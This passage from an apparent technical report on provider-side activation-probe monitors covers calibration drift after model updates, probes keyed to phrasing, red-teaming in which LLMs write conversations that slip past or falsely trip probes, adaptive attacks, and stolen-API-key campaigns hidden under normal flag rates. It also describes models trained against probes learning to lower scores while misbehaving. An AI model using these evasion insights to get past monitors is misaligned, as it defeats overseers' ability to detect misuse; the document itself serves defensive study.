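Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a rise of this size in practice. They trained a probe on the original Mistral-7B, an open model, then applied it to the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. A later update to the instruction-following version had the opposite effect on another probe, reducing detection from 73.8% to 36.5%, and AUROC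 again barely changed.

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 such comparisons and fell by more than half in one. All 18 probes would have passed Duan's AUROC criteria. Most of the large changes came from turning a base model into an assistant, which a provider does before release. The rate changed by a factor of two or more in three of the nine comparisons that mostly started from a finished assistant.

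Such a shift would be worse for a campaign monitor than for a single-exchange filter, because its errors accumulate. In the earlier sequential-test example, if an update raised the ordinary flag rate from 2% to the campaign rate of 10%, ordinary accounts would reach the alarm limit as fast as campaign accounts. After an update, the provider should therefore stop adding to accounts' running totals until it has measured the new rate.

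When the model changes, the provider can easily reset the probe's threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a threshold that 1% of them exceed. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts in nine comparisons, and the average false positive rate returned to 0.98–1.02% in all of them. However, the new threshold doesn't restore any detection ability the probe has lost, and the stored prompts must be harmless. The ten highest scores out of 1,000 determine the threshold, so when the researchers replaced ten prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful requests.

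Training a new probe after a model update doesn't take much computing. One of Anthropic's studies used about 70,000 labelled prompts. For a provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day, running that many prompts through the updated model would take about 0.7% of a day's computing, if the lengths are similar. Checking the new probe takes more work, especially if it scores the model's answers, because the updated model may answer the old prompts differently.

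A provider can also make a probe less reliable by training the model against it. The model may learn to produce a lower score while the unwanted behaviour continues. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes refitting the probes during training to account for changes in the model's activations. The provider could also keep a separate probe for monitoring and never train the model against it.

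### Keeping stored vectors comparable

Old vectors are harder to replace than old probes, because the provider may already have deleted the text they came from. Duan's matrix could translate new activations so they could be compared with the old vectors, but Duan tested it only with probes. Shire and Kim found that translated activations preserved the ranking of harmful and harmless texts but often left the false positive rate far from its target. The provider would probably also need to reset the threshold for judging two queries similar.

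Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid translation by describing each text through its relation to a fixed set of example texts, called *anchors*. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x), then measure its angle to the vector of each anchor:

r(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

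With 300 anchors, every text gets 300 angles, whatever the model's size. When the model changes, the provider runs the anchors through the new one and needs no labels. Probes trained on these angles in one model kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC when the researchers moved them to another model. They also degraded less than ordinary probes after fine-tuning.

A probe can still fail when moved to another model. A probe for unsafe answers had an AUROC of 0.95 when trained and tested on the same model, and 0.86 when moved to another model in the original group. It averaged only 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, though this estimate is noisy because few of the model's answers were unsafe. A probe for correct maths answers also did little better than guessing on GPT-OSS-20B, even though a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. A provider that stored such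 angles might be able to compare queries from before and after an update, but Bakker and Louizos tested only probes.

The provider could instead keep one *reference model* that never changes and run all traffic through it only to compute activations. A reference model with 4 billion parameters would add about 6% to the computing needed for a served model with 70 billion. Running the full-sized old version would roughly double the computing needed to process the text. Either way, the activations would no longer come from the model under attack, so a text embedding model that needs less computing might work equally well.

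### Subject matter instead of purpose

A probe learns whatever separates its harmful training examples from its harmless ones, which may be phrasing rather than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this by making harmful prompts harmless while keeping their phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes that were over 98% accurate on the original test prompts classified only 8–37% of the edited ones as harmless. Rewording the edited prompts raised that share to 83–100%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

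The training data made this shortcut easy because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with different styles. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, made the comparison harder with 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair were on the same topic and had a similar form, but only one asked for something harmful. Analysing a malicious program in an authorised investigation can involve much the same vocabulary as adapting it for an attack. Probes on five open models caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones.

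The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83–93% of pairs, but a single threshold may not work across topics. Suppose two requests about malware score 8 and 7, and two about phishing score 5 and 4, with the harmful one higher each time. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful phishing request also flags the harmless malware request. A monitor could do better by comparing each score with the usual score for that topic. Training on matched pairs also recovered the distinction on all three models where Schwarz tried it. But no amount of training would let the probe detect whether a customer has permission to investigate an attack if the text doesn't show it.

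Better training examples may not be enough to prevent false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes still reacted to isolated scientific terms after training on plenty of harmless scientific text. They blame the usual ways of combining token scores, which let a few high scores decide the result. Their probe averages the scores in every run of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages. Neighbouring runs overlap, so one alarming word can still affect all eight. To counter this, they add a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. They report a 36% gain in detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

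Another remedy is to add a classification question after the user's text and read the activations there. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that this helps probes generalise to new data, but does not claim that the probes then measure real harm.

### What red-teaming found

*Red-teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) red-teamed probes that detect high-stakes conversations, built using the method of McKenzie and colleagues. They used language models to write conversations that might mislead the probes, and another language model to judge the actual stakes. The table lists some of the errors they found.

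| Error | Type of conversation |
|---|---|
| False alarm | A trivial purchase with intimidating legal terms |
| False alarm | An emergency-room patient asking about the wi-fi |
| False alarm | A fictional class exercise about a financial crisis |
| Missed | Important administrative work in flat, procedural language |
| Missed | Vague hints at a serious personal problem |

Most of the false alarms came from serious vocabulary or settings, while the missed cases described serious matters in ordinary terms. The missed cases matter more for campaigns because such a probe might score routine work too low, such as the supplier lookups and price quotes in the procurement case that Anthropic reported.

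With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the attacker, 49% of the conversations meant to escape one probe succeeded, as did 76% of those meant to cause a false alarm. These figures come from a deliberate search for mistakes, so they don't estimate error rates in ordinary traffic. Results also varied widely between runs, with one attacking model succeeding 78% of the time in one run and never in two others. Some of the judge's labels were debatable too, such as "high-stakes" for trouble updating the postal address on an investment account.

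### Adapted attacks

Blandfort and Graham note that attacks adapted to activation monitors have lowered the monitors' detection rates. These results came after a 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, claimed that activation monitors withstand attacks better than text classifiers at any level of attacker access. The claim is plausible because a customer can choose the words of a request but can't set the activations directly.

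Much of that later evidence assumes that the attacker can read the activations or retrain the model, which a provider's customers normally can't do. Tests without such access gave mixed results. The selected Gemini probe did worse than a text-reading model on story-like rewrites, but GAVEL did better than GPT-4 on padded conversations. He et al. also tested models fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers, and probes from the original models still reached an AUROC of about 0.99. AUROC measures only ranking, so the old thresholds might still have failed. Activation monitors don't seem to be reliably harder to fool than text monitors, and the result depends on the particular monitors and attack.

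The workshop paper also claimed that probes and text classifiers make unrelated mistakes. This claim has held up better, since Anthropic's probe and classifier worked best together. If each monitor missed 20% of attacks, 4% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, and 20% would if they always missed the same attacks. Real pairs fall somewhere between, and an attacker who adapts to both will push the figure towards 20%.

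The provider can retrain its monitors on the attacks it catches. It can also use some probes only to investigate accounts, never to block requests. Attackers would have trouble practising against a probe whose result doesn't affect anything they can observe.

### Traffic that the provider cannot see or separate

An attacker with a stolen API key sends requests through someone else's account. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes research by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One seller offers a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claims about the tool's results. If someone ran a campaign this way, each company would receive only part of it, mixed with the key owners' own traffic.

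Suppose a business sends 10,000 honest queries over 100 days and a probe flags 2% of them. A thief adds 100 campaign queries, of which the probe flags 10%. The expected number of flags is 200 + 10 = 210 out of 10,100, so the account's flag rate rises from 2.00% to about 2.08%. An entirely honest account with the same number of queries would have 202 flags on average, with a standard deviation of

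√(10,100 · 0.02 · 0.98) ≈ 14

It would have 210 or more about 30% of the time, so the thief's effect is well within normal variation.

A shorter window helps if the thief works quickly. If all 100 campaign queries arrive on one day, along with the usual 100 honest ones, that day has about 12 flags instead of the four expected from 200 honest queries. The table shows the chance of catching the thief at different false alarm limits, assuming errors are independent.

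| Window | Permitted false alarm rate | Flags needed | Chance of catching the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1% for the whole period | 236 in 10,100 queries | about 4% |
| One day | 1% each day | 10 in 200 queries | about 77% |
| One day | 0.01% each day | 14 in 200 queries | about 31% |

The 77% figure depends on a 1% daily false alarm rate, which could give an honest account up to a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 100 days. Limiting the rate to 0.01% a day keeps the 100-day chance near 1%, but the monitor then misses more than two thirds of such thefts. A thief who sends one query a day would escape the daily test almost entirely. CUSUM, the running total described earlier, doesn't require the provider to choose a window in advance, but making its alarm more sensitive still produces more false alarms.

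The owner of a stolen API key may notice the theft first, since the charges appear on their bill. A provider can also alert the owner when requests come from a new network or an unfamiliar tool. Companies could in principle check suspicious queries against each other's records, but raw activations from different models can't be compared directly. The companies would need anchors (reference inputs run through every model) or a shared embedding model, and the vectors they exchanged might reveal customers' text.

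This monitoring doesn't work once an attacker moves to an open-weight model on a rented server. Help Net Security reports that mentions of such models on the forums rose sharply. Forum posts measure interest rather than use, but stricter monitoring could push more attackers to these models. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may accept a weaker model, but someone who wants to copy Claude has to query Claude, directly or through a relay.

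### Blocking at once or watching silently

Once the monitor finds a campaign, the provider can block it immediately or keep watching. Blocking limits the harm but tells the operator that something gave the campaign away. The red-teaming study suggests how much such information can help an attacker. GPT-5 got 8% of its conversations past the probe in the first round, before it had any feedback, and 64% in the second half of the rounds. However, it learned after each round which attempts had worked and why, whereas a real attacker would learn only that a request had failed or an account had been closed. Hiding the detection also does little against someone who keeps retrying.

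Watching can reveal more of the operator's accounts, but the known ones stay active in the meantime. Suppose the provider knows of K accounts in a campaign that would last another T days. If it watches for d days, finds m more accounts and then closes all of them for good, waiting reduces the total use of the campaign's accounts if

m · (T − d) > K · d

If a provider watches 100 known accounts for three days before closing them, it allows 300 more account-days of use. Suppose it finds 50 more accounts in that time. If the campaign would have lasted 30 days, closing those 50 after day three prevents 1,350 account-days of use. If the campaign would have lasted only five days, closing them prevents 100, and the provider should have acted at once. The calculation assumes that the provider would never have found the extra accounts otherwise and that the operator doesn't replace closed accounts,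 although the Alibaba operators did replace theirs.

The formula also treats every account-day as equally harmful. That may be reasonable for copying, where each day yields another batch of answers, but one answer about a biological weapon could do more damage than months of copying. A provider can refuse such requests immediately and leave the account open while it looks for others. The model sometimes refuses requests without a monitor, so the operator learns less from a refusal than from a closed account. Closing the linked accounts together, some time after the queries that exposed them, also makes it harder for the operator to work out what went wrong.

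An honest customer whom the monitor blocks by mistake will notice and can appeal. If the provider silently observes the customer instead, their work isn't interrupted, but the provider may examine their conversations for weeks without them having any chance to object.
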